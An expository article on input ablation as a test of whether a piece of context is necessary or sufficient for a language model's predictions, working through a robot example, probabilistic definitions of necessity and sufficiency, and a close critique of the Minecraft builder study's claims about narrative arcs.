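# Testing whether a piece of context is necessary and sufficient for a model's predictions through input ablation

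## What it means to supply or withhold a piece of context

An input ablation tests which parts of its input a predictive model needs. A researcher runs the model on its usual input, then again with some of that input removed or replaced, and compares the predictions. If the prediction fails without a passage, the passage looks necessary. If the prediction succeeds with only that passage, the passage looks sufficient. Both conclusions are easy to get wrong, often because it is unclear what the passage is supposed to be necessary or sufficient for.

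The models in question are mostly language models. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) gives the standard description of a language model, which computes the probability of the next word from the words before it. Those earlier words are its context. Context includes everything the model receives as input when it makes a prediction. In a chat, this is the whole conversation so far, and for some models it includes images. For an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, much of the context is text the model itself produced, and *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) lists plans, reflections, interpretations of tool output and intermediate responses.

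An action, for such a model, is usually text in a fixed format that another program can execute. Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher (2024), in *Nebula*, trained a language model on recorded sessions of the video game Minecraft in which one player tells another what to build out of coloured blocks. The model outputs lines such as "place orange 1 3 0", which puts an orange block at those three coordinates. Given what the players have said and built so far, the model predicts the action correctly if it produces the same line as the human builder's move. This makes predictions easy to check, but it defines "correct" by what one person happened to do.

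The word "ablation" comes from surgery. Allen Newell introduced it to artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, where it meant removing a component to see how well the system works without it. In that older sense, the removed part belongs to the system rather than to its input. *Cross-Model Comparative Loss for Enhancing Neuronal Utility in Language Understanding* (2023) uses the word for setting the output of chosen neurons to zero, and treats trimming the input as a special case in which those neurons are input neurons.

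*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) uses both an internal test and an input ablation. The internal test runs a model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaces some of the numbers the model computes along the way with the corresponding numbers from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The input ablation takes a quiz question about the first US president that includes the words "Hint: B", deletes the hint, and runs the same model again without changing its internals. Replacing the numbers helps locate where in the model a piece of information has its effect. Deleting the hint shows only whether the answer depended on it, but anyone who can send text to a model can do it.

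### The four conditions

Suppose Ana has just moved house and a robot is helping her unpack. A red, a blue, a green and a yellow crate stand in the hall, all closed and unmarked. Early on, Ana mentions that the glasses are in the blue crate. She then talks for a while about a late delivery and keeping the front door clear. Finally, she tells the robot to put the glasses on the top shelf. A language model receives the conversation as text and has to output the robot's next command. The correct command is "move blue top".

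The piece of context being tested is the remark about the blue crate. Ana's final instruction stays in every version of the input, since without it there is no action to predict. (Some researchers remove even that part. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark of questions about images, includes a run with the image but no question, because models can sometimes pick the right answer from the list of options alone.) With the instruction kept, there are four versions of the input.

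| Condition | Earlier talk in the input | What a careful reader could do |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The remark, the delivery, the door | Move the blue crate |
| The piece alone | The remark | Move the blue crate |
| Everything but the piece | The delivery, the door | Guess among four crates |
| Neither | Nothing | Guess among four crates |

The full-context baseline is the model's score when it is given all the context. A withholding test compares this baseline with the score on everything except the piece, which gives evidence about whether the piece is necessary. A supply test compares the baseline with the score on the piece alone, which gives evidence about whether the piece is sufficient. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) includes both comparisons in a benchmark for models that select the words behind their answers. It calls the withholding score "comprehensiveness",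 which *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) interprets as necessity.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) sets out the everyday logical sense of the two terms. One thing is sufficient for another if having the first guarantees the second, and necessary if the second never occurs without the first. A piece of context is therefore not necessary if the model succeeds when it is withheld, and not sufficient if the model fails when it is supplied. Real models succeed on some examples and fail on others, so in practice researchers replace "never" and "guarantees" with probabilities and differences in score.

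The "neither" condition is needed, even though no one expects a model to do well on it, because a model may give the right answer by default. Suppose the model moves the blue crate whenever it has no context. It then passes the supply test perfectly, even though the remark has contributed nothing. Carton and colleagues found this problem in a model that flags personal attacks in comments on Wikipedia edits, which answered "no attack" when given an empty input. For a harmless comment, the human annotators had correctly marked no words as evidence, and this empty evidence scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency. They correct for this by measuring every score against what the model does with no input.

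A remark can also be sufficient without being necessary. If Ana says later, while talking about the door, that the robot should be careful with the blue crate because it is full of glasses, her first remark is still sufficient. But withholding it no longer causes a drop, because the same information appears elsewhere in the conversation. Such redundancy occurs in real data. One comment in the Wikipedia set contains two insults, of which the annotator marked only one, and Carton and colleagues report a sufficiency of 1.0 and a necessity of 0.001 for the marked words. Conversely, a remark can be necessary without being sufficient. If Ana instead says at one point that the glasses came from her aunt, and at another that her aunt's crate is the blue one, the robot needs both remarks and has to guess if either is missing.

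In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the same four conditions on questions that come with an image. They give models both the image and the text, the image alone, the text alone, or neither. They call the evidence redundant if either input alone is enough, and synergistic if only the two together are enough.

A supply test also removes any context that might count against the piece. If Ana had added that she had since moved the glasses to the green crate, the remark alone would still produce "move blue top", and the command would be wrong, but the test would not reveal the error. The rest of the input can also push the prediction the other way without directly contradicting the piece. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) describe a film review that a model rated as more likely to be positive when it received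 only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when it received the whole text. They conclude that a sufficiency score measures the influence of the surrounding words as much as the merits of the piece. This seems right, and it means that "sufficient" always means sufficient when the model receives nothing else.

### Three claims in the same words

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the information in one type of Minecraft dialogue segment is "both necessary and sufficient for action prediction". This could be a claim about the task of building from instructions, one dataset of recorded games, or one trained model. Nearly every result of this type is ambiguous in the same way.

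The claim about the task is that nobody, regardless of the model, could work out the right action without the information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency in a similar way for systems that look up documents before they answer. A context is sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Such cases can be settled by careful reading. In the version of Ana's story with a single remark, the claim about the task is true.

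The claim about the dataset is that the information helps to predict the recorded answers. Suppose the removal company has logs of a thousand jobs like Ana's, and in 950 of them the glasses were in the blue crate because the company prefers to pack glass in blue. A program that always answers "blue" matches 95% of the record without any remark, so the remark can add at most five percentage points. This dataset therefore hardly requires the remark, although no one could be sure of the crate in any single house without being told.

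A model trained on those logs may have learned only the company's habit, or it may have learned to follow what the customer says. In the first case, the claim that its predictions depend on the remark is false, but the logs don't show which case holds. It is hard to tell these cases apart by withholding the remark on the logged examples, because a model that follows remarks will probably fall back on blue when it receives none, and will be right 95% of the time. Editing the remark to say that the glasses are in the green crate is a better test, because only a model that follows remarks will then move the green crate.

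Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran an experiment of this kind in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or neither. On a well-known dataset, a model that saw only the hypotheses reached 70% accuracy, against 91% for a model that saw both sentences. Some researchers had taken such hypothesis-only results as a sign that models trained on this kind of data ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger picked examples that a simple model or a hypothesis-only model got right, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, they replaced a premise that put her in a lush green field with one in which she crosses the Sahara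 on the ox.

On seven of the eight kinds of edit, the model trained on both sentences gave the new correct label 75% to 90% of the time. On the eighth, which turned a neutral pair into one where the hypothesis follows from the premise, it did so 42% of the time. So the trained model mostly used the premise, even though a model could predict many of the labels in this data without it. That result comes from one model architecture on closely related data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covers more tasks and datasets, found that models trained on full inputs do sometimes rely on the shortcut of using only part of the input. Whether they do depends on the task and the data. A high score on partial input is therefore a reason to test the model trained on full inputs, but doesn't by itself show that the model relies on the shortcut.

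A model can also depend on something the task does not require. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied months of real conversation between ten people and an AI companion. They gave a model ten earlier messages under the heading "earlier turns from this chat", and the same ten under the heading "retrieved memories". The second heading contained no information that any reply needed, but with it the model brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, including in replies to messages that needed nothing from the past.

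A withholding test can also mislead when the model can't use the context it is given. Zhang and colleagues mention a question about finding the resting-potential points on a graph of a nerve signal, which nobody can answer without the graph. But a model that reads charts badly will fail with or without it, so removing the graph doesn't lower the score and the graph looks unnecessary. They also describe a question about the colour of a sidewalk, where the image shows the answer but "gray" is the obvious guess. Removing the image hardly changes the score here either. Since the score can stay flat because the model can't use the evidence or because it doesn't need it, it makes sense to check the full-context baseline first.

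A correct answer also doesn't prove that the context was sufficient. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Background knowledge may explain some of these correct answers, but others remained after the researchers excluded questions that the models could answer with no context. Models can apparently sometimes reach the right answer by combining partial evidence with a good guess.

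### Why researchers run these tests

Researchers who want to explain a model's behaviour need evidence about the model, and evidence about the data is a poor substitute. A model may justify its answer with a passage that any human would find convincing but that had no influence on the output; DeYoung and colleagues introduced their two scores to catch this. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a simple model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so changing a person's index could not change the prediction. Yet one common way of assigning credit to inputs still gave the index some, because it correlates with the inputs that the model did use. Such credit is useless to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, but it may be just what a biologist needs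 when looking for genes that affect a drug response, since the biologist cares about the patients rather than the model.

Others want shorter inputs, which take less compute to process. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that on real conversations, models often did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. In multi-turn mathematics, removing a model's own earlier answers even recovered some lost performance, perhaps because a premature answer had misled it. To justify shortening the input, it is enough to show that a given model does no worse on a given kind of traffic. But Behnam and colleagues found that only 3.4% of the messages in a random sample depended on anything outside the current thread, so a system that drops everything older would barely lower the overall score while failing on those messages.

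Benchmark designers also use these tests to check that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. If a set of questions is meant to test vision, models should do badly without the images, but often they don't. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set that requires expert knowledge.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two sources of such success. A model may already know the answer, as when a question asks how tall the refrigerator is and most refrigerators are about the same height. Or the questions may follow a pattern that a model can learn. In one benchmark of spatial reasoning, for example, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". To look for such patterns, the researchers train a text-only model on part of the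 test set and score it on the rest. This tests the dataset itself. A model without that training could score low even if the patterns were there.

Some recent benchmarks are much harder to solve without their visual inputs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on all 522 of its tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. Many of the passes came on questions with two possible answers, where a guess is right half the time.

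## The Minecraft builder study and its claim

Chaturvedi and colleagues base their claim about necessity and sufficiency on four scores from two trained models. The conclusions those scores support depend on the input each model received, which is easier to understand with some knowledge of the game.

### The game and the score

*Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019) introduced the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which contains the dialogues from 509 two-player games. One player, the Architect, can see a target structure made of coloured blocks. The other, the Builder, has to build a copy without seeing it. Only the Builder can place or remove blocks. The Architect can watch the Builder work, and the two communicate by typed chat.

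The software gives every cell of the building area three coordinates, but the players never see them, so the Architect has to describe places in words, often by referring to what is already there. In *BAP v2*, Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues (2025) quote a Builder who asks where a yellow figure 6 should start. The Architect answers "behind the 7 from your perspective", where the 7 is another shape made of blocks.

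Jayannavar, Narayan-Chen and Hockenmaier (2020), in *Learning to execute instructions in a Minecraft dialogue*, turned the logs into a prediction task. They stopped a game at a point where the human Builder placed or removed blocks, gave a model some of what came before, and asked it to predict the Builder's next moves. The corpus yields 3,709 examples for training and 1,616 for testing, and no target structure appears in both sets. There are 7,623 possible moves, since the Builder can place a block in one of six colours in any of the 1,089 cells or remove the block already there.

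Their score, net-action F1, measures the overlap between the model's moves and the human's after cancelling moves that undo each other. In one game a Builder puts a yellow block on the ground beside a column, takes it away, and puts one higher up. Only the last placement counts. The score is then

F1 = 2 × matching moves ÷ (moves predicted + moves recorded)

with the counts added up over the whole test set. If the human's net result is three placements, and the model predicts four, two of which match in both colour and cell, F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57.

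### From the short input to the narrative arc

The 2020 model, the Neural Builder, received the current blocks as a three-dimensional grid and the dialogue as text. Jayannavar and colleagues trained a separate model on each of three amounts of text. The shortest was the Architect's last message plus anything the Builder typed after it. A longer version had everything either player had typed since the Builder's second-to-last round of building. The longest added the round of building between those messages, written as tokens such as "builder putdown red", which include the colour but not the position. With the simplest version of the grid, the scores were 0.118, 0.124 and 0.146, in order of increasing text length.

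More text helped, but how much depended on the rest of the input. In the richest version, the grid also marked the last five changes and gave each cell's position relative to the Builder. The scores were then 0.157, 0.187 and 0.188, and listing the previous building moves added almost nothing. The marks may have made the list redundant, but they can't fully explain the result, because the list still added 0.015 when the grid had the marks but not the relative positions.

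The longest text became the Neural Builder's standard input. It consists of the previous instruction, the actions that followed it and the current instruction, so it is still short compared with a whole game. It works well when instructions and actions alternate neatly. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, the Architect asks for one more blue block on top of each of the middle ones, the Builder adds two blue blocks, and the Architect then asks for an orange block on top of each of the two blues. The Builder can place the orange blocks without knowing what was said before this exchange.

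In real dialogues, a Builder may stop halfway through a job to ask "there?" The 2020 scheme starts a new round of building whenever anyone types, so it splits that job in two. After two such interruptions, the short input no longer includes the instruction that the Builder is carrying out. Chaturvedi and colleagues wanted a unit that matched the whole job, and they found one in an annotated version of the corpus.

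*Discourse Structure for the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus* (Thompson, Hunter and Asher, 2024) describes the annotation. Three linguists and two specialists in language processing annotated dialogues that were already divided into units, each about one clause or one round of building. They linked the units with 16 types of relation, such as Correction, which links "not quite" to the blocks being corrected, and Narration, which links one high-level instruction to the next. A narrative arc is the dialogue and actions from one such instruction until the next begins.

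*Learning by seeing and discussing* (Chaturvedi and Thompson, 2024), slides from a talk, gives a short example. The Architect asks for a blue block to the right and another under the green block. The Builder puts down two blue blocks and asks, "Like that?" The Architect replies that the last block should be red. The Builder removes a blue block and puts down a red one, and the Architect says okay. The Architect then asks the Builder to repeat the structure on the other side. Because this is a new instruction, it closes the arc and opens another.

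This arc contains two rounds of building, and a model has to predict each of them. Before the two blue blocks, the arc contains only the opening requests. Before the red block, it also contains the two blue blocks, the Builder's question and the Architect's correction. The short input at that point contains the same material. On these definitions, the arc contains more than the short input only from the third round of building onwards.

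Suppose the Architect had said that the other block was still in the wrong place instead of saying okay. The short input would then begin with "Like that?" and leave out the request that says where the other block belongs, while the arc would still contain it. But if the Architect had asked for the red block to go one cell lower, the short input would have been enough, since it includes the red block's position. A long arc therefore helps with only some instructions.

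Most arcs are fairly short. In Thompson and colleagues' counts, more than half of the Narration links join units at most four apart, although the longest spans 63.

### Two models and four scores

For their baseline, Chaturvedi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama models, training them further on new examples. The input was the entire dialogue and all building moves up to the point of prediction, written as text. On the test set, Llama-2-7B scored 0.326, Llama-2-13B 0.338 and Llama-3-8B 0.392. They named the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B Nebula.

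Nebula's score is nearly double the 0.20 that Chaturvedi and Thompson report for the Neural Builder, and their slides present the longer input as a remedy for the short one. The comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the longer input, because the model changed too. Swapping one Llama for another with the same history changed the score by as much as 0.066. The published comparison doesn't include a Llama trained on the short input, which would have separated the two effects.

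To test whether the arc is sufficient, Chaturvedi and colleagues fine-tuned a second Llama-3-8B on the arc up to the current instruction and the worldstate, a text list of the blocks already standing when the arc began. This is a retrained ablation, meaning that a separate model is trained and tested on the reduced input. The second model scored 0.380, which they describe as comparable to 0.392, and they conclude that the arc is sufficient.

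To test necessity, they selected the 254 test items, about 16% of the test set, where the short input has less content than the arc. They ran the arc-trained model on these items twice, once with the arc and once with the short input, adding the worldstate both times. This is a fixed-model ablation because only the input at test time changed. The score fell from 0.349 with the arc to 0.311 with the short input, and they conclude that arcs are crucial for predicting actions.

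| Model trained on | Input at test time | Test items | Net-action F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Whole history | All | 0.392 |
| Arc and worldstate | Arc and worldstate | All | 0.380 |
| Arc and worldstate | Arc and worldstate | 254 with longer arcs | 0.349 |
| Arc and worldstate | Short input and worldstate | The same 254 | 0.311 |

### Is the arc sufficient?

The gap of 0.012 on the test set is small. On the validation set, a separate group of games held back during training, the whole-history model scored 0.398 and the arc-trained model 0.363. That gap of 0.035 is almost as large as the 0.038 drop that Chaturvedi and colleagues count as evidence of necessity. The test set deserves more weight, and the two gaps come from different items. Still, treating a gap of this size as negligible in one experiment and important in the other is awkward, especially as neither has an estimate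 of uncertainty.

A larger problem is that the arc-trained model always receives the worldstate, so the experiment never tests the arc alone. The worldstate matters because the model has to answer in coordinates, and an Architect who asks for an orange block on top of each of the two blues gives none. If the blue blocks were placed in an earlier arc, the current arc doesn't show where they are, so it is insufficient on its own for any model. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that location descriptions often refer to blocks from earlier instructions.

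The experiment tests whether the arc and the worldstate together can replace the whole history. This is a substantial reduction, since it reduces all the earlier building to a list of its results and removes all the earlier conversation.

Some of that conversation could be useful. In *MDC-R*, Madge, Camilleri and colleagues (2025) annotated what the players' phrases refer to in about a hundred of these dialogues. In one, the Architect says at the start that they will build a gate with a bell. The pair build two pillars, a beam and then the bell, which the Architect afterwards calls "the bell". A model that receives only a late arc and a list of blocks has the bell's coordinates but no information that those blocks form a bell, though it might recognise the shape. Madge and colleagues point out that players sometimes use such names without introducing them, so the Builder must be able to work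 out what they refer to by looking.

The same difficulty arises at the end of the example arc from the slides. The next arc opens with a request to repeat "that structure", meaning the one the pair have just finished, on the other side. The worldstate lists the structure's blocks but doesn't distinguish them from everything else on the board. The arcs are therefore only "relatively self-contained", as Chaturvedi and colleagues describe them.

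If the earlier conversation matters in cases like these, there are three possible reasons why the gap on the test set is so small. Such cases may be rare, the coordinates may usually be enough, or the whole-history model may get these cases wrong too. There is some evidence for the last of these. Chaturvedi and colleagues gave that model 1,368 artificial instructions such as "Build a 3 × 3 red square", with no earlier dialogue. It built the right shape 73% of the time, but never built a diamond. When the shape was right and the instruction also specified a location, the location was right only 38% of the time, even though any of the four corners counted as "in a corner".

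A model that misplaces blocks after such plain requests will gain little from knowing which structure "that" refers to. In *BAP v2*, Jayannavar and colleagues also identify spatial reasoning as the main bottleneck in this task. They note that Nebula's input lacks the Builder's position and orientation, which the human Builder knew and which phrases like "to your left" depend on. A model with better spatial skills might benefit more from the whole history than from the arc, but the result for Llama-3-8B can't show whether it would.

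### Is the arc necessary?

Chaturvedi and colleagues compare two inputs, neither of which contains the conversation before the arc. On the 254 items, the short input is the most recent part of the arc. Their comparison therefore shows whether the beginning of a long arc is useful to a model that already has the end of it. A withholding test would instead remove the arc from the whole history and keep the earlier conversation.

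The arc includes the current instruction, so a proper test would keep that instruction and delete the rest of the arc from the history. For many items this would change nothing, because the arc so far contains only the instruction. It is reasonable to restrict the comparison to the 254 items where the short input cuts something off, but the result then provides no evidence about the other 84% of the test set.

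On the 254 items, the short input keeps 89% of the score (0.311 out of 0.349). Taken at face value, this is weak evidence that the beginning of the arc is strictly necessary. But the percentage is hard to interpret because the study didn't test the model with only the worldstate and the current instruction. If the model scored 0.25 that way, the earlier part of the arc would add 0.099, and the short input would lose more than a third of that gain. If it scored 0.05, the short input would lose about an eighth of the gain.

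Part of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar form of the input. In training, the input dialogue always began with a high-level instruction. The cut-down version can begin in the middle of a negotiation, with a question like "Like that?" or a correction of blocks whose placement is missing from the input. This mismatch between training and test inputs, called distribution shift, can lower the score even when the missing text contains nothing useful. It may be mild here, because the training data included plenty of short arcs and only the way the text begins is new. If it has any effect, it probably makes the beginning of the arc look more important than it is.

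Which worldstate goes with the short input also matters. If it lists the blocks that were standing when the arc opened, blocks placed early in the arc are missing from the short input. The model might then be unable to build on a block because the input omits it, and the drop would reflect missing blocks as much as missing conversation. If the worldstate is up to date at the point where the short input begins, the model lacks only the earlier words and the order of the moves. Chaturvedi and colleagues write only that the model receives the "world-state" along with the short input.

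Even a clear drop in performance with the short input would not show that the arc's boundaries matter, because the arc is also longer. Any extra stretch of recent dialogue might help just as much. To check, one could give the model a window of the same average length as the arcs, placed regardless of where the arcs begin. If the model did as well with that window, the discourse structure would be unnecessary, and the result would only show that models need more than two instructions' worth of text.

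### Arcs marked in hindsight

The arcs in both experiments come from people who annotated finished dialogues. A robot builder would have to decide, as each message arrives, whether it opens a new arc or continues the current one. Thompson and colleagues tested how well a parser, a program that predicts the links between units, can do this. It first reached an F1 of 0.50 on Narration links. It often missed the long ones, so they added a rule that closes an arc when the Architect gives an instruction that results from completed building work or from the Architect's approval of it. This raised the score to 0.69 on whole dialogues. With human annotations of the other relations, the rule reached 0.96, so most of the remaining errors come from the parser's predictions of those relations.

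The score of 0.380 therefore shows how useful arcs are when a person has drawn the boundaries. With automatic boundaries, the model would sometimes lose the beginning of a job or receive part of an earlier one. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that the parser recovers arcs "to a relatively high degree". That is fair for this kind of parsing, but we can't infer from it how the builder would score with the parser's arcs.

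Hindsight could also leak information about the answer. Suppose the Architect says "put a red one there", which could correct a blue block or begin a new step. An annotator can look at what the Builder did next, and if the Builder removed the blue block, the message was probably a correction and belongs to the same arc. But the model has to predict those moves, so the place where its input begins would give it a small hint about whether to remove something. The effect may be slight, since most messages are probably clear without looking ahead, but it would favour the arc over any input cut without hindsight.

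### The qualified claim

Chaturvedi and colleagues state the claim more carefully in their introduction than in their results section. In the introduction, they claim that parts of the "linguistic and nonlinguistic context" are necessary and sufficient for the model to understand an instruction "to the degree provided by the baseline".

This answers some of the objections. The nonlinguistic context can include the worldstate, so the claim need not be about the arc alone. The claim is also about what a language model needs, which is narrower than a claim about what any reader would need. "Sufficient" means good enough to match a model that scores 0.392, which is still far from building the right structure. With these qualifications, the test results support the claim of sufficiency fairly well, though the validation results support it less.

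The qualification helps the claim of necessity less. Under it, the arc is necessary if a model without the arc scores below the baseline. Testing this requires comparing the short input with the whole-history model on the same 254 items, but Chaturvedi and colleagues give no whole-history score for those items. They compare the short input with the arc instead. The whole-history model may well score close to 0.349 on those items, since the two models score similarly on the full test set, but it could also score lower. Even a clear shortfall would show only that the short input is too short, because some other selection from the history might match the baseline without following the arcs.

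The data are a reasonable argument for using arcs to shorten the input, but a much weaker argument that the model needs them. On this corpus, a Llama-3-8B trained on human-annotated arcs and a list of standing blocks scores within 0.012 of one trained on the whole history, at least on the test set. For the 16% of items with longer arcs, cutting the arc down to the short input lowers the arc-trained model's score by 0.038.

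In slides from November 2024, the month the Nebula paper appeared, Chaturvedi and Thompson repeat the four scores and add no new conditions. They state the idea more cautiously, writing that an arc is "likely to have all the relevant information". In *Llamipa*, Thompson, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2024) worked on drawing the boundaries without hindsight by fine-tuning a language model to predict discourse links as a dialogue unfolds. They consider this essential for using the links in practice. Training and testing the builder on arcs from such a parser would show how much of the 0.380 depends on human annotators who knew how each dialogue ended.

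## How necessity and sufficiency are defined and scored

The Minecraft study infers that arcs are necessary because an average score fell from 0.349 to 0.311 when text was withheld. We can't tell from this fall how many individual predictions needed the withheld text. A few may have failed completely without it, or many may have become slightly worse, and some may have improved. To tell these cases apart, we need a definition of necessity that applies to single predictions and a count of the predictions that meet it.

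### From logic to probability

In logic, the statement "the model moves the blue crate only if Ana's remark is in the input" means that whenever the model moves the blue crate, the remark is in the input. This is equivalent to saying that whenever the remark is missing, the model leaves the blue crate alone. Watson and colleagues point out that the two are no longer equivalent when "whenever" is weakened to "usually when".

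Suppose a researcher collects 100 conversations like Ana's. In 50 of them, someone says the glasses are in the blue crate, and the model moves that crate in 45. In the other 50, nobody says this, and the model moves the blue crate in 15. The remark is present in 45 of the 60 conversations where the model moves the blue crate, or 75%. The model does not move it in 35 of the 50 conversations without the remark, or 70%. Either percentage could measure how necessary the remark is.

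Watson and colleagues choose the first of these forms and define

sufficiency = P(the model gives the answer | the piece is present)

necessity = P(the piece is present | the model gives the answer)

In the example, sufficiency is 45/50, or 0.90, and necessity is 45/60, or 0.75. The two scores are like a detector's precision and recall. If someone used the remark to predict when the model will move the blue crate, 90% of the predictions would be right (precision), and they would cover 75% of the moves (recall).

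The recall-like score depends heavily on which inputs are collected. If the researcher adds another 50 conversations without the remark, and the model again moves the blue crate in 15 of them, necessity falls to 45/75, or 0.60, although the model hasn't changed. This is reasonable if the goal is to learn how much of a model's behaviour in a set of conversations occurs alongside one kind of remark. It is a poor measure of how deleting the remark would affect a particular prediction.

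The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed measures for that purpose, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2000, sets out three of them. Let X be 1 if the piece was in the original input, and let Y be 1 if the model gave the answer. Y₁ is the value Y would take for the same item with the piece, and Y₀ is the value without it.

probability of necessity = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

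probability of sufficiency = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

probability of necessity and sufficiency = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

The probability of necessity is the chance that, in cases where the piece was present and the model gave the answer, the model would not have given it without the piece. In the example, there are 45 such conversations. If the researcher deletes the remark from each and the model stops moving the blue crate in 27, the probability of necessity is 0.60. The probability of sufficiency uses the 35 conversations where the remark was absent and the model did not move the blue crate. If adding the remark makes the model move it in 28 of them, the probability of sufficiency is 0.80.

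A withholding test closely matches Pearl's necessity. A supply test differs from Pearl's sufficiency because Pearl adds the piece to an otherwise unchanged input, whereas a supply test also removes everything else. The two agree if the starting point is the "neither" condition. The score is then the share of items the model solves with the piece alone, out of those it fails with neither. This score also excludes answers that the model would have given by default.

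Watson and colleagues show that Pearl's necessity is a kind of sufficiency, since it is the chance that removing the piece is enough to prevent the answer. Both of Pearl's conditional probabilities describe the effect of changing the piece. Unlike the recall-like score, they don't measure how often the model reaches the same answer by other routes.

### What two success rates leave open

Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of items with a piece of context and 50% without it. The 20-point difference is the share of items where the piece caused success minus the share where it caused failure, and the two averages don't show how large either share is. For example, the piece could have caused success on 20% of items and failure on none, or success on 30% and failure on 10%.

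| When the model succeeds | Share of items if the piece never hurts | Share of items if it hurts as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| With the piece and without it | 50% | 20% |
| Only with the piece | 20% | 50% |
| Only without the piece | 0% | 30% |
| In neither case | 30% | 0% |

The piece is both necessary and sufficient, in Pearl's joint sense, on the items that the model solves only with it. Tian and Pearl give the limits on their share. If p₁ is the success rate with the piece and p₀ the rate without it, then

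max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ probability of necessity and sufficiency ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

If a model's accuracy is 0.70 with the piece and 0.50 without it, the share of items it solves only with the piece is between 0.20 and 0.50. The share can't exceed 0.50 because the model solves half the items without the piece. The two accuracies can't narrow this range further, since every value in it is consistent with them.

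The uncertainty is larger still for the two conditional probabilities. Of the items the model solves with the piece, it would fail between 29% (20/70) and 71% (50/70) without it. Of the items the model fails without the piece, it would solve between 40% and 100% with it. These ranges hold only if the presence of the piece is unrelated to an item's difficulty. Input ablation easily meets this condition because the researcher runs every item with and without the piece.

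The difference of 0.20 is exact only if adding the piece never turns a success into a failure, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) relies on the same assumption to calculate the joint probability for the steps of a model's written reasoning. The assumption is doubtful for this kind of text because a wrong step can lead a model to a wrong answer, and models in multi-turn mathematics sometimes did better after researchers removed their earlier answers.

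The limits above treat every output as a success or a failure. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved the tightest limits for any number of inputs and outputs. Their result suits tests that edit the piece instead of deleting it. Suppose a researcher writes four versions of Ana's remark, one for each crate, and the model moves the right crate in 90% of conversations for each version. The model then follows all four versions in at most 90% of conversations. The share could be as low as 60%, because the 10% of failures for each version may occur in different conversations.

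### Running the same item twice

In medicine and law, these limits are often the best anyone can do. A patient with a headache either takes an aspirin or doesn't, so nobody sees both results for the same headache. Shu and Li say this is why such probabilities generally can't be determined exactly from data.

A researcher can run a language model on the same item repeatedly, starting afresh each time. If the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, one run with the piece and one without give both results. The researcher can then fill in the four rows of the table by counting, without needing limits or monotonicity. It remains somewhat uncertain how far the counts apply to new items. The method also requires comparing results item by item, and many papers report only averages.

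Most language models can also generate output by random sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. Two runs may therefore differ by chance. Suppose a piece of context has no influence, and the model succeeds 70% of the time with or without it. If the two runs are independent, the model will succeed with the piece and fail without it on 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of items. A researcher who compares single runs would wrongly count the piece as necessary for those items.

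Running each input many times gives good estimates of an item's two success rates, but it doesn't fully restore the counterfactual, because the same rates are compatible with different probabilities that the model succeeds only with the piece. For example, a model might solve an item with probability 0.7 with the piece and 0.5 without it. The software could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and give the right answer when the number is below 0.7 with the piece, or below 0.5 without it. If both runs use the same number, the model succeeds only with the piece when the number is between 0.5 and 0.7, which happens 20% of the time. The software could instead give the right answer without the piece when the number is above 0.5. Both success rates stay the same, but the model now succeeds only with the piece when the number is below 0.5, which happens 50% of the time. If the two runs draw their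 numbers independently, the figure is 35%.

The same range of 0.20 to 0.50 therefore recurs within a single item. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explains the general problem, which is that two descriptions of a random process can give the same effect for every change but different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for anyone who knows only a model's output probabilities and treats the model as a deterministic process with added noise.

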